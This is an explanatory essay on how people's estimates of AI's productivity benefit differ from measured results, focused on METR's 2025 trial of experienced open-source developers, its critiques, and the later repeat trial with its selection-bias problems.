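# Gaps between the benefit people think AI gives them and the benefit that is measured

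## What it means to misjudge the benefit of AI help

In a trial run by METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI systems, sixteen experienced programmers believed that AI tools had shortened their tasks by about 20%, but the tools had made them 19% longer (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). This is the best-known example of a wider problem. When researchers can check people's impressions of how much AI helps them against a clock, a grade or a company's records, the two can disagree badly.

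The *perceived benefit* of AI is what a person says it did, or will do, for the speed, quality or value of their work. The *measured benefit* is the difference AI made compared with work done without it, according to timing, grading or records. The *perception gap* is the perceived benefit minus the measured benefit, so it is positive when people overestimate the help and negative when they underestimate it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of trials in software and medicine, cites a laboratory experiment in which participants underestimated how much a coding assistant had helped them.

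### The time nobody sees

If a programmer repairs a fault with AI in 60 minutes and says that AI saved her 15 minutes, she is estimating that the repair would have taken her 75 minutes by hand. Nobody can observe this *counterfactual time*, the time the same person would have needed for the same task under the other condition. She can't measure it by repeating the repair, because she now knows where the fault was and how to fix it. A colleague could try the repair by hand, but a colleague has different skills.

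People judge how much AI helps them against their sense of how fast work normally goes, and AI can shift that sense. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), an interview study of system administrators (the people who keep an organisation's computers running), describes workers who judged themselves against the AI-assisted pace even when they worked by hand. One of them compared a full day of manual work with 15 to 30 minutes using AI. Such a shift could push people's estimates of AI's benefit up or down. Manual work may come to feel slower than it is, which would lead them to give AI too much credit, or they may take the faster pace for granted and stop crediting AI at all. The interviews can't show which happens, because nobody timed the work.

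The actual time a task would take without AI can also change. Becker and colleagues point out that programmers who rely on AI for long enough may lose some of their skill at working without it. AI would then look more useful in a comparison partly because their unaided work had got worse.

People can estimate AI's effect before or after they do the work. When they make a *forecast*, they don't yet know how long the work will take with AI or without it. When they make a *post-hoc estimate*, they know one of those two times, so one might expect the estimate to be much more accurate. In the METR trial, the programmers gave two forecasts for each task, one with AI and one without, and then a single overall estimate at the end of the study. They made that last estimate from memory, about weeks of mixed work, so it doesn't show how much they thought AI had helped on each task.

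### Time, quality and value

People who say AI helped them may mean that the work took less time, or that they produced better work in the same time, with fewer errors or clearer documentation. Measuring only time would not detect the second benefit. METR (2026) reported that some programmers in a later trial noticed that, for the same task, the code quality or the amount of testing and documentation depended on whether they could use AI.

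Value is what the work is worth to the person, the team or the employer, and it is harder to determine than time saved. AI can save a lot of time on work that has little value. METR (2026), which reports on a survey of 349 technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it matters little to the project. This is one reason people surveyed tend to report larger gains in speed than in value.

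*Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a person's speed or the value of their work, and METR (2026) defines separate versions for time and for value. A speed uplift of 2 means that a person works twice as fast, while a value uplift of 2 means that they produce twice as much value in the same working day. An uplift figure means little unless the reader knows which version it refers to.

### The arithmetic of a 60-minute task

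Return to the programmer who finished in 60 minutes and believes that the repair would have taken 75 by hand. The usual way to state AI's effect on time is the *change in completion time*:

change in completion time = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

She believes AI changed her repair time by 60 ÷ 75 − 1, or −20%, where a negative figure means that AI saved time. She thinks she did 75 minutes' work in 60 minutes, which would mean she worked at 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25 times her normal speed. People often mistakenly convert "20% less time" to "1.20 times as fast". A speed of 1.20 times normal implies that the manual repair would have taken 72 minutes and that AI saved under 17%.

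The general rule is that the speed factor equals 1 ÷ (1 + change in completion time), with the change written as a decimal. For a task that takes 60 minutes with AI:

| Time without AI | Change in completion time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 240 minutes | −75% | 4.00 |
| 120 minutes | −50% | 2.00 |
| 90 minutes | −33% | 1.50 |
| 75 minutes | −20% | 1.25 |
| 60 minutes | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50 minutes | +20% | 0.83 |
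| 30 minutes | +100% | 0.50 |

Time savings cannot exceed 100%, while the speed factor has no ceiling, so claims of very large uplift look more dramatic as factors. People mix the two scales in everyday language. Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a 50% productivity boost in an internal survey. If "productivity" there means speed, their tasks took a third less time, not half. Becker and colleagues acknowledge a mild abuse of language in using "speedup" and "slowdown", which describe rates, for a percentage change in time.

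Researchers also have to convert speed factors to changes in time before averaging them. If one person reports a factor of 2 and another a factor of 0.5, the average factor is 1.25, which looks like a time saving of 20%. If each answer is converted first, the changes in time are −50% and +100%, and their average is +25%, meaning that work took longer with AI on average. This matters in practice because METR collected its programmers' forecasts in units of time but asked for the final estimate as a speed factor.

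Suppose a fair comparison showed that the repair would have taken 50 minutes by hand. AI added 20% to the time, but the programmer thought it had removed 20%, so her perception gap is 40 percentage points. As a ratio, the gap is 1.20 ÷ 0.80 = 1.5. Her only error was in estimating the manual time, and her estimate of 75 minutes was 1.5 times the true value. The ratio is the same whether one compares times or speeds (1.25 ÷ 0.83 is also about 1.5), but the difference in percentage points is not.

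Lobentanzer calculates the gap in the METR trial both as a difference and as a ratio. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut task time by 24%, but measured time rose by 19%, a difference of 43 percentage points. For the ratio, Lobentanzer writes that tasks took about 56% longer than the programmers expected (1.19 ÷ 0.76 is nearer 1.57, but the inputs are rounded). That wording assumes that the programmers correctly forecast how long the tasks would take without AI. They could have misjudged the times both with and without AI, so the ratio strictly compares the believed effect of AI with the measured effect. It doesn't measure how far each task overran its forecast.

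### How researchers get at the missing time

Nobody can know how long a particular task done with AI would have taken without it, but a *randomized trial* can estimate the average difference over many tasks. Researchers randomly choose which tasks or people get AI, so hard and easy tasks are split roughly evenly between the two groups. If the difference between the groups' average times is too large to be explained by chance, it can be attributed to AI. A trial can therefore show that AI slowed a group down on average without showing whether it slowed a particular person on a particular task.

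Random assignment also can't correct a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. In its later trial, METR heard from one programmer who held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. If many participants do this, the trial leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most, and its average understates the benefit.

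Much of the evidence comes from software, where work leaves unusually good records, so a few software terms recur. Many projects are open source, so anyone may read the code and propose changes. A *pull request* is a proposed change submitted for review. A *maintainer* is a person responsible for the project who decides which changes to accept. Reviewers check the code for correctness, speed and the project's style, and often send it back with comments. A change is *mergeable* if a maintainer could accept it without substantial further work.

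An automated test is a small program that runs code and checks whether it gives the expected result. An *automated grader* scores code by running a fixed set of these tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI model a real project and a real bug report, then grades the model's fix by whether it passes the project's tests. A fix can pass the tests and still not be ready to merge, because tests check what the code does and a maintainer also cares how it is written.

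An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for example by editing files, running the code and correcting its own mistakes. Agents make even the observed time less reliable. Several programmers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken them.

### Why a wrong impression matters

Organisations buy AI tools because they expect a benefit, and they often commit the money before anyone has measured one. Lobentanzer argues that purchasing and investment follow expectations, but the review offers no purchasing data to support this. Still, firms probably consider what their own staff tell them about a tool.

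Users' impressions also reach the companies that build the tools. Cursor, the AI code editor that most of the METR programmers used, counts how many lines of AI-written code each user accepts. Accepting a line shows that the user thought it worth taking at that moment, but not that the task ended sooner, and some accepted code needs heavy repair an hour later. A company that guided its product by acceptance alone would be optimising for how useful the code seems when the user accepts it.

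Misjudging the benefit matters most in estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a forecaster at that AI safety organisation calculated that a real fourfold speedup of the staff would shorten the forecaster's median estimate of the time until automated coding from four years to about 1.3. The forecaster guessed that the actual speedup was roughly 1.55 times. Such estimates are also relevant to safety decisions. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 5, one question was whether AI had accelerated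 the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy, and Anthropic concluded that it had not.

### When a difference counts as a perception gap

The staff's 4 and the forecaster's 1.55 are estimates of different things, so the difference between them doesn't establish a perception gap. Anthropic asked its staff about output on projects that people would have worked on regardless. The forecaster guessed how much faster the staff would have to do everything, including meetings, to make up for losing AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who thinks self-reports should be discounted, started from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce and arrived at about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents on the value of their research. That is an estimate of a third quantity, and none of the three figures is a measured benefit.

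A belief and a result show a perception gap only if they concern the same quantity, the same people and the same tasks. Many striking contrasts do not meet this condition. For example, Microsoft advertised that DAX Copilot, a tool that drafts doctors' notes, saves five minutes per patient visit, while one of the studies that Lobentanzer reviews found a saving of about 46 seconds of documentation time per patient. The difference is a good reason to distrust the advertisement, but it doesn't show whether the doctors in the study misjudged their own work, because the five minutes was the vendor's figure for the whole visit.

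Other studies record only the perceived benefit. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of 38,375 American adults that a third of workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour a week or more. Nobody timed these workers, so the gap between the perceived and actual savings could be large, small or negative.

A difference between whole bodies of research isn't clear evidence of misjudgment either. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of coding assistants, finds that studies of perceived productivity lean more positive than studies with objective measures, and it warns against treating the two as interchangeable. Misjudgment may well explain some of that difference, but some may come from who took part, what they worked on, and when. METR notes that the most relevant experiments mostly date from 2024 or earlier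 and the most relevant surveys from 2025 or later, and AI improved a great deal in between. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both survey answers and field-experiment results for the same population on the same metric.

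## The 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers

Before METR's trial, most evidence on coding assistants was of two kinds. Some researchers timed people on small, self-contained exercises that look little like professional programming. Others counted lines of code or pull requests in real workplaces, but those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI tends to write longer code and makes it easy to split one change into several. Becker and colleagues wanted to study real work with a measure that AI couldn't inflate, so they timed tasks that programmers had defined before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

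### How the trial worked

METR recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects. Fifty-one filled in a survey of interest, the researchers narrowed them down to about twenty, and the results cover sixteen. METR stopped collecting work from three others, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

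Each programmer listed tasks they wanted to do on the project anyway, such as fixing a reported bug or adding a feature. METR asked them to break up any task longer than about two hours. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Partway through the study, they also began rating how familiar that type of task was and how much they would have to look up. After they had given these answers, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on the task. AI was allowed on 136 of the 246 completed tasks and forbidden on 110.

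On tasks where AI was allowed, the programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor could suggest the next lines as they typed, answer questions about the code, or run an agent. METR paid for the subscriptions and trained everyone in a half-hour call, until they could get the agent to change a file in their own project and could undo the change. On the other tasks, they could use ordinary search engines but no generative AI.

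The programmers did the tasks in whatever order they preferred and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each change to the project's normal review and fixed what the reviewer objected to. METR paid them $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry, but the researchers worried that a bonus for each finished task would encourage people to split up tasks or lower their standards.

### Who held the stopwatch

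The programmers in this trial reported the "measured" times themselves. They recorded how many minutes they actively worked before submitting a pull request and how many they spent responding to the review. If a reviewer took three days to reply and the programmer then spent 20 minutes on corrections, only the 20 minutes counted.

The study casts doubt on self-reports, but its own results relied on times the programmers reported. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the length of the screen recordings instead. The slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the programmers' notes on the same tasks. So the programmers knew quite well how long they had worked, but misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

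Nobody had reviewed 27 of the pull requests by the end of the study, so the researchers assumed each needed the average correction time, which was 15 minutes for tasks with AI and 9 minutes for those without. They also tested two extreme assumptions. The slowdown was 23% if every unreviewed task with AI needed an hour of corrections and those without AI needed none, and 14% if the reverse was true.

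### How 34% became 19%

Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average than tasks without it. This raw comparison overstates the effect because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the coin flip, the programmers had forecast that the tasks in that group would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other group. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

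Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression, a formula fitted to all 246 tasks at once:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time the task took, F is the programmer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI equals 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was not. The term ε stands for everything else that made a task quicker or slower than expected. The numbers α and δ describe how actual times relate to forecasts in general. That leaves β, which is the difference between two tasks with the same forecast when one allows AI and the other doesn't. The formula works with logarithms, so β has to be converted back:

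change in completion time = e^β − 1

A β of about 0.174 corresponds to 19% more time, since e^0.174 ≈ 1.19. This works even if the forecasts are inaccurate, as long as they carry some information about which tasks are big. The programmers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment couldn't have influenced them.

A rough calculation accounts for most of the correction. The AI tasks were forecast to be about 9.4% bigger (116 ÷ 106). Dividing 1.34 by 1.094 gives about 1.22, which lowers the slowdown from 34% to about 22%. The last few points probably come from the logarithms, which give a handful of very long tasks less influence than an ordinary average does.

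The 95% confidence interval around the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The data fit a trivial slowdown about as well as a severe one, and they fit a time saving poorly.

### What everyone expected of a two-hour task

METR also asked outsiders to predict the result while the trial was still running. It recruited 34 economists, most of them academics or doctoral students, and 54 machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies. They read a description of the trial's design and the projects, and METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate prediction. The table shows how long each group's average prediction implies a task would take with AI if it takes two hours without it.

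| | Change in completion time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' post-hoc estimate | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |
| Confidence interval of the result | +2% to +39% | 122 to 167 minutes |

The experts were further off than the programmers, who knew their own projects. The programmers also had a better opportunity to learn, but after weeks of recording how long every task took, they had lowered their average estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%. The final gap between the perceived and measured effects was 39 percentage points, or 47 minutes on the two-hour task.

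The 20% comes from one question in the exit survey, which asked the programmers for a speed factor describing how much AI had changed the time the tasks took. The researchers weighted each answer by the number of tasks the person had finished, so a programmer who finished 28 tasks counted fourteen times as much as the one who finished two.

### Good at judging tasks, wrong about AI

The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, and about equally good whether or not AI was allowed. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for tasks without it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

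A correlation doesn't show whether forecasts are too low overall, though. Someone whose forecasts are always half the true time has a correlation of 1. The published figures are enough to estimate the average times, which can be compared with the forecasts. The tasks took 2.0 hours on average, and those with AI took 34% longer than those without, which implies about 135 minutes with AI and 101 minutes without. The programmers had forecast an average of 87 minutes with AI and 106 minutes without. So on average they forecast their unaided work almost correctly, but their work with AI took over 50% longer than they expected.

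The developers' post-hoc estimate is even harder to reconcile with their own notes. If the 135 minutes they spent on the AI tasks was a 20% saving, those tasks would have taken about 169 minutes without AI. Before starting, they had forecast 116 minutes without AI, and their forecasts for the tasks they did without AI were, if anything, slightly too long. Nobody asked them to add up these figures before answering the survey, and apparently few of them did.

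The programmers could often tell which of two tasks suited AI better, although on average they expected AI to speed them up when it slowed them down. When Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much time the programmers expected AI to save, the slowdown shrank steadily as the expected saving rose. On tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time, AI didn't slow them down.

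### What the recordings showed

Joel Becker, one of the trial's two lead researchers, said in the podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that the team at first found the data unbelievable. They watched many hours of the recordings to check whether something had gone wrong, and mostly saw people working in reasonable ways.

METR then had people label by hand what the programmer was doing in 128 recordings, to within about ten seconds. The recordings totaled 143 hours, or 29% of all the time worked in the trial. METR threw out recordings that were badly broken, that showed cheating, or whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 74 recordings totaling 84 hours.

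When AI was allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a smaller share reading or searching for information. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for answers and checked the results. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often. One programmer said he spent the waits on Twitter, and another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

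These shares may not apply to longer tasks, because the labellers started with the shorter recordings. Many programmers also didn't record small corrections after a review.

### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues listed 21 possible causes of the slowdown and looked for evidence on each in the recordings, surveys and task data. They found evidence for five, unclear evidence on ten, and evidence against six. They call this analysis speculative. Each comparison uses only some of the 246 tasks, so the subgroups quickly become too small to support firm conclusions.

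The slowdown is puzzling because AI was optional, and programmers who wanted to finish quickly could stop using it if they noticed it was slowing them down. Yet in the labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks, they worked without it only about 16% of the time. Over-optimism, one of the five supported causes, would explain why they kept using AI, because they thought it was helping. Their misjudgment would then be part of the reason for the slowdown. The direct evidence for this is thin, however, since it consists only of the programmers' wrong estimates.

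The developers may have knowingly accepted slower work because AI made it feel easier. One said that working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. The researchers classed this explanation as "unclear". It could explain why developers used a tool that slowed them down, but not why they reported saving time when the survey asked specifically about time.

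Unreliable AI tools can slow developers down even when using them is optional. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a task with AI before he deleted everything and wrote the solution himself. Suppose that each attempt takes ten minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and that 44% succeed. Each success then has to replace more than about 23 minutes of manual work (10 ÷ 0.44) to save time overall. A short task in familiar code may take less than that by hand.

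The evidence also supports familiarity as a cause of the slowdown. AI slowed the programmers more on the types of task they knew best and on tasks they could do from memory, but several praised its help with things that were new to them. One programmer used AI when he first worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares changes. He thought he would have needed three more hours without it. He may be right, but the programmers as a group were wrong when they made the same kind of estimate.

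The two remaining supported causes concern the projects. First, they were large and complicated, and AI sometimes made stray edits in unrelated parts of the code that took time to find and remove. Second, they depended on unwritten knowledge. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because some old data would break without it, but the model lacks this information unless someone provides it. Small new projects involve much less of this knowledge, and the researchers say their results are consistent with large time savings there.

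Among the unclear causes, growth in task size deserves the most attention because it would change what the 19% slowdown means. If developers built more than they had planned because they had AI, part of the extra time went into extra work. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time when AI was allowed, although a difference that large could be chance (p = 0.16) and longer code isn't always more useful. On the other hand, developers who said AI had made their tasks grow were slowed down less than the rest. The finished pull requests looked similar in quality under both conditions.

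The researchers found evidence against several more mundane explanations for the slowdown. The programmers mostly used the best models then available. They used AI on tasks where it was forbidden in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings, at least once by accident. Some had switched to Cursor from a different kind of editor, but AI still slowed those who used comparable editors under both conditions by 24%. It slowed those who completed every assigned task by 21%, so abandoned tasks don't seem to explain the result.

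### Sixteen people and a coin

The trial drew a lot of criticism, much of it about its size. In *Are developers finally out of a job*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) also objects to calling it a randomized controlled trial, since it had no separate control group and all sixteen programmers worked under both conditions. This objection is mostly about terminology. The trial randomly assigned tasks to conditions, so each programmer contributed to both sides of the comparison, and differences in skill largely cancel out.

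Recht's more serious point is that the programmers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flip, and one task can affect the next, for example because the programmer is tired or has got better at using the tool. If they did the tasks without AI while fresh and left the AI tasks for the evening, AI would look slower than it is, and randomization doesn't prevent this. Becker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and can't rule it out because they didn't see the programmers' whole working days. However, no programmer reported choosing tasks this way, and the habit would have to be common and its effect large to produce the entire result.

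Recht also distrusts the regression because, as he reads it, it assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same factor. That assumption is false, since about three quarters of the programmers were slowed down and the rest were not. But because AI use was assigned at random, β still estimates an average effect even if the effect differs from person to person. Recht would rather see only the average and spread of the times under each condition. That simpler comparison gives the 34% slowdown, which is larger and noisier than the regression's estimate.

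The interval is wide enough that it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact figure of 19%. The researchers also calculated the interval in several other ways, and most gave similar answers. One method repeatedly resamples both the programmers and their tasks, to allow for the possibility that sixteen other people would have behaved differently, and it gave a somewhat wider interval. Because the original interval starts at 2%, it would not have to widen much to include zero.

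### Were they bad at using Cursor?

Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, and critics argued that METR had timed people who were still beginners with the tool. If so, the programmers should have improved with practice. The researchers excluded up to the first eight of each person's AI tasks and found a similar slowdown. They also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

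At first, only one programmer in the trial appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and AI had sped him up by roughly 25%. Critics who thought the skill takes longer to learn often cited this result. After the paper appeared, a second programmer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks lowers the estimate for the experienced group to about zero. With at most two such programmers, the trial can't establish how much an expert would have gained.

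The programmers' inexperience with Cursor doesn't explain why the result surprised people. METR had told the outside experts that 25% of the programmers had used Cursor, fewer than the true share, and the experts still predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

Some programmers said being in the study led them to use AI more than was sensible. The exit survey asked whether they had used it as they normally would, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Those who used it normally seem to have been slowed down less, but the groups were small and the researchers saw no clear effect.

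### The choice of tasks and people

The tasks were real but not representative of the programmers' work. One programmer described them as the usual tasks "sampled from the small end", and they didn't include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs. It's hard to say which way this biased the result, because short, clearly described tasks should suit AI but also suit experts who can do them from memory.

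The trial may also have put off developers who relied heavily on AI, since taking part meant working without it on about half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would probably not join a future round for that reason. If heavy users stayed away and were also the people who benefited most, the trial understates how much AI helped programmers in general. Even then, the sixteen participants could still have been wrong about how much it helped them.

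Quentin Anthony, one of the sixteen developers, published his own account. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that AI cut his completion time by 38% and that he was one of four participants who were faster with it. He attributed the others' poor results to people treating the tools as a "magic bullet". His explanation fits the hour that his colleague lost before giving up on AI. But no programmer did more than 28 tasks, and when tasks vary this much in length, an individual's result can change a great deal if a few long ones are assigned to the same condition. With sixteen such noisy results, some developers will appear much faster or slower with AI than others even if it affects everyone alike. Anthony may well have used AI better than the others, but the 38% figure is weak evidence that he did.

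### Why METR trusted the misjudgment more

METR wrote in August 2025 that when its researchers decided how to present the results, they thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". They expected the misjudgment to occur in more settings than the slowdown, which they suspected might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

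The confidence interval implies a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale. The measured effect is about 2.2 standard errors from no effect and about 5 from the 20% time saving that the programmers believed in, if that 20%, an average of sixteen answers, is treated as exact. If the true effect had been zero, there would have been no slowdown, but the programmers would still have been 20 percentage points too optimistic. Most of the objections to the trial, if valid, could eliminate the slowdown but would still leave the result far from the programmers' own estimate. Recht considers a precise measurement impossible with this design, but still concludes that people are far too optimistic about the gains.

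METR still led with the slowdown. It was confident it had measured a real effect in this group, and felt that "developers overestimate" would understate that. It was also wary of steering readers towards the conclusion its own staff found more believable. The slowdown was in tension with METR's earlier research, which had found that AI could complete increasingly long tasks by itself, and METR thought it important not to play down such a result.

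The evidence for this misjudgment also has weaknesses. It comes from a single question to sixteen people, and METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a programmer's last task. The recruitment material may also have led programmers who were unsure to guess that a speedup was the expected answer. The sign-up link contained the words "ai-speedup", the instructions welcomed people to a "Human Uplift Pilot", and METR told them that they might like to know whether AI "actually speeds you up". Becker told McKenzie that he didn't want to claim from such a small experiment that people are systematically too optimistic, only that their reports of speedup are unreliable.

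### A result about early 2025

The programmers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Coding agents had been everyday products for only months. Becker told McKenzie that the team wasn't claiming the slowdown still existed when they published, let alone that it would last. Even then, METR had early signs that agents working alone could often write the core of the code change a task required, though they tended to leave out tests and documentation. Better models could be expected to reduce several of the causes supported by the evidence, above all the tools' unreliability.

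The 19% figure comes from programmers who knew their code extremely well and used tools that have long since been replaced, so it doesn't measure how AI affects programmers now. The misjudgment doesn't depend on the quality of the tools in the same way, because a better tool can still be less helpful than it seems. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to find out, among other things, whether people's estimates had become more accurate as the tools improved. It later judged the new data unreliable, mainly because many more programmers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

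## The repeat trial with newer tools

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread quickly among open-source programmers during 2025, and METR wanted to know whether AI still slowed them down. That August, it began a new trial that kept the main parts of the old design, including the forecasts, the random assignment of tasks and the developers' own timekeeping.

Ten developers from the first trial returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, many of which were smaller and newer. Half of the participants had at least ten years of experience. The 57 developers supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR paid them $50 an hour, a third of the first trial's rate.

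Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) and warned there that the data were unreliable.

| | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

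Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. If the trials are treated as independent, +19% and −18% are about 2.3 standard errors apart. But the first figure covers all sixteen original programmers, and the second covers only the ten who were willing to take part again. It's odd that the newcomers saved less time than the veterans, since AI ought to help more in small, young projects, but that difference is only about one standard error and may be due to chance.

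METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of its work that winter, says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The February announcement calls the same data very weak evidence for the size of any increase in speed. I trust the announcement's wording more because of who and what dropped out of the trial.

### The work that never reached the coin flip

More developers than before told METR they did not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they chose. One programmer from the first trial was torn, wanting to help with the research but really liking AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

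An invented example shows what this does to the estimate. A developer has four tasks, and each would take her 100 minutes by hand.

| Task | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a subtle bug | 100 | 105 | +5% |
| Adjust a familiar feature | 100 | 95 | −5% |
| Write a set of tests | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Convert old files to a new format | 100 | 20 | −80% |
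| All four | 400 | 280 | −30% |

AI cuts her total time by 30%. Suppose she doesn't want to convert the files by hand, so she never submits that task. The other three take 300 minutes by hand and 260 with AI, so the trial would measure a saving of 13%. If she also withholds the tests, the measured saving is zero. Random assignment doesn't correct this error because it only covers the tasks she submits. Recruiting a thousand developers with the same habit would make the estimate more precise, but wouldn't correct the error either.

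Better tools can make the error worse. If a new model writes the tests in 20 minutes, her true saving rises to 40%. She used to withhold only the file conversion, but now she withholds the tests too, so the estimate falls from 13% to zero. METR expects this problem to grow as developers' expectations rise.

The example assumes that she knows which tasks AI helps with. If she wrongly thought AI was best at the familiar feature and held back only that one, the estimate would rise to 38% and the trial would overstate AI's benefit. So METR's view that its figures are probably a lower bound depends on the developers' judgment, which the first trial had called into question. But the programmers in that trial mainly misjudged the average effect. They could often tell which of two tasks suited AI better, which is the judgment needed here, so I think METR is probably right about the direction of the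 error.

METR notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias, but even a minority could change the average considerably. One participant held back 20-hour jobs because AI could finish them in 2 hours, which would have been a 90% saving. If one task in ten were like that and the rest averaged a 4% saving, the average saving over all of them would be about 13%. METR also suspects that the developers it lost include the most active users of AI, who may be the most interesting ones to study.

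The lower pay probably drove some people away too. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI mattered more than money, but the pay rate and the tools changed at the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. At $50 an hour, the man with the 20-hour jobs would have earned $1,000 for doing one by hand and $100 for doing it with AI. He still avoided them, which would make sense if he valued his time at more than $50 an hour or found the work miserable, and he did say that it would be painful.

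### Unfinished tasks and uncounted minutes

Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they did submit if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Unfinished tasks have no completion time, so if developers give up on the ones that turn out to be long and tedious, the average time without AI comes out too short and AI looks less helpful than it is.

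Agents also make completion time hard to define. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something unrelated for the 40 minutes that it runs, and then check the result for 10 minutes. If the job would have taken her 50 minutes by hand, AI saved 60% of the time if she reports the 20 minutes of her own attention, but added 20% if she reports the full hour. The first trial counted active minutes, so 20 is the better answer, but someone who switches between three agents may not know how many minutes each job took. This error could make the estimate of AI's effect too high or too low.

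Some developers said that once they had agents, they attempted different kinds of work and favoured what AI does well. Economists would call this shift towards tasks that AI has made quicker *task substitution*. It makes the tasks inside the trial differ from those outside it, and makes time a less reliable measure of value. METR considered these problems less serious than the people and tasks missing from the trial.

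### How much could the missing tasks change?

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine how much the effect of AI varied. TFD fitted the same kind of regression as METR to all the developers together and found a time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

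That difference is in the direction we would expect if developers can tell which tasks suit AI, but the cut-off is crude. A 50-minute task can never qualify, even if AI does all of it, while an eight-hour task qualifies with a modest time saving. TFD also tried more than one cut-off and deliberately chose one that produced a large difference.

To compare developers, TFD used a model that estimates a separate AI effect for each one. Such models pull individual estimates towards the group average, because a few lucky tasks can make anyone look fast. The model estimated an average time saving of 7%, and a saving of 25% for the developer who gained most.

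TFD then asked what the overall figure might be if half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing. The missing developers are all assumed to be as good with AI as the best one in the trial, and AI is assumed to save 7 percentage points more on the missing tasks (the difference between 12% and 5%). This amounts to averaging four equal groups:

| | Submitted tasks | Withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|
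| Developers in the trial | 6% saved | 13% saved |
| Developers who stayed away | 25% saved | 32% saved |

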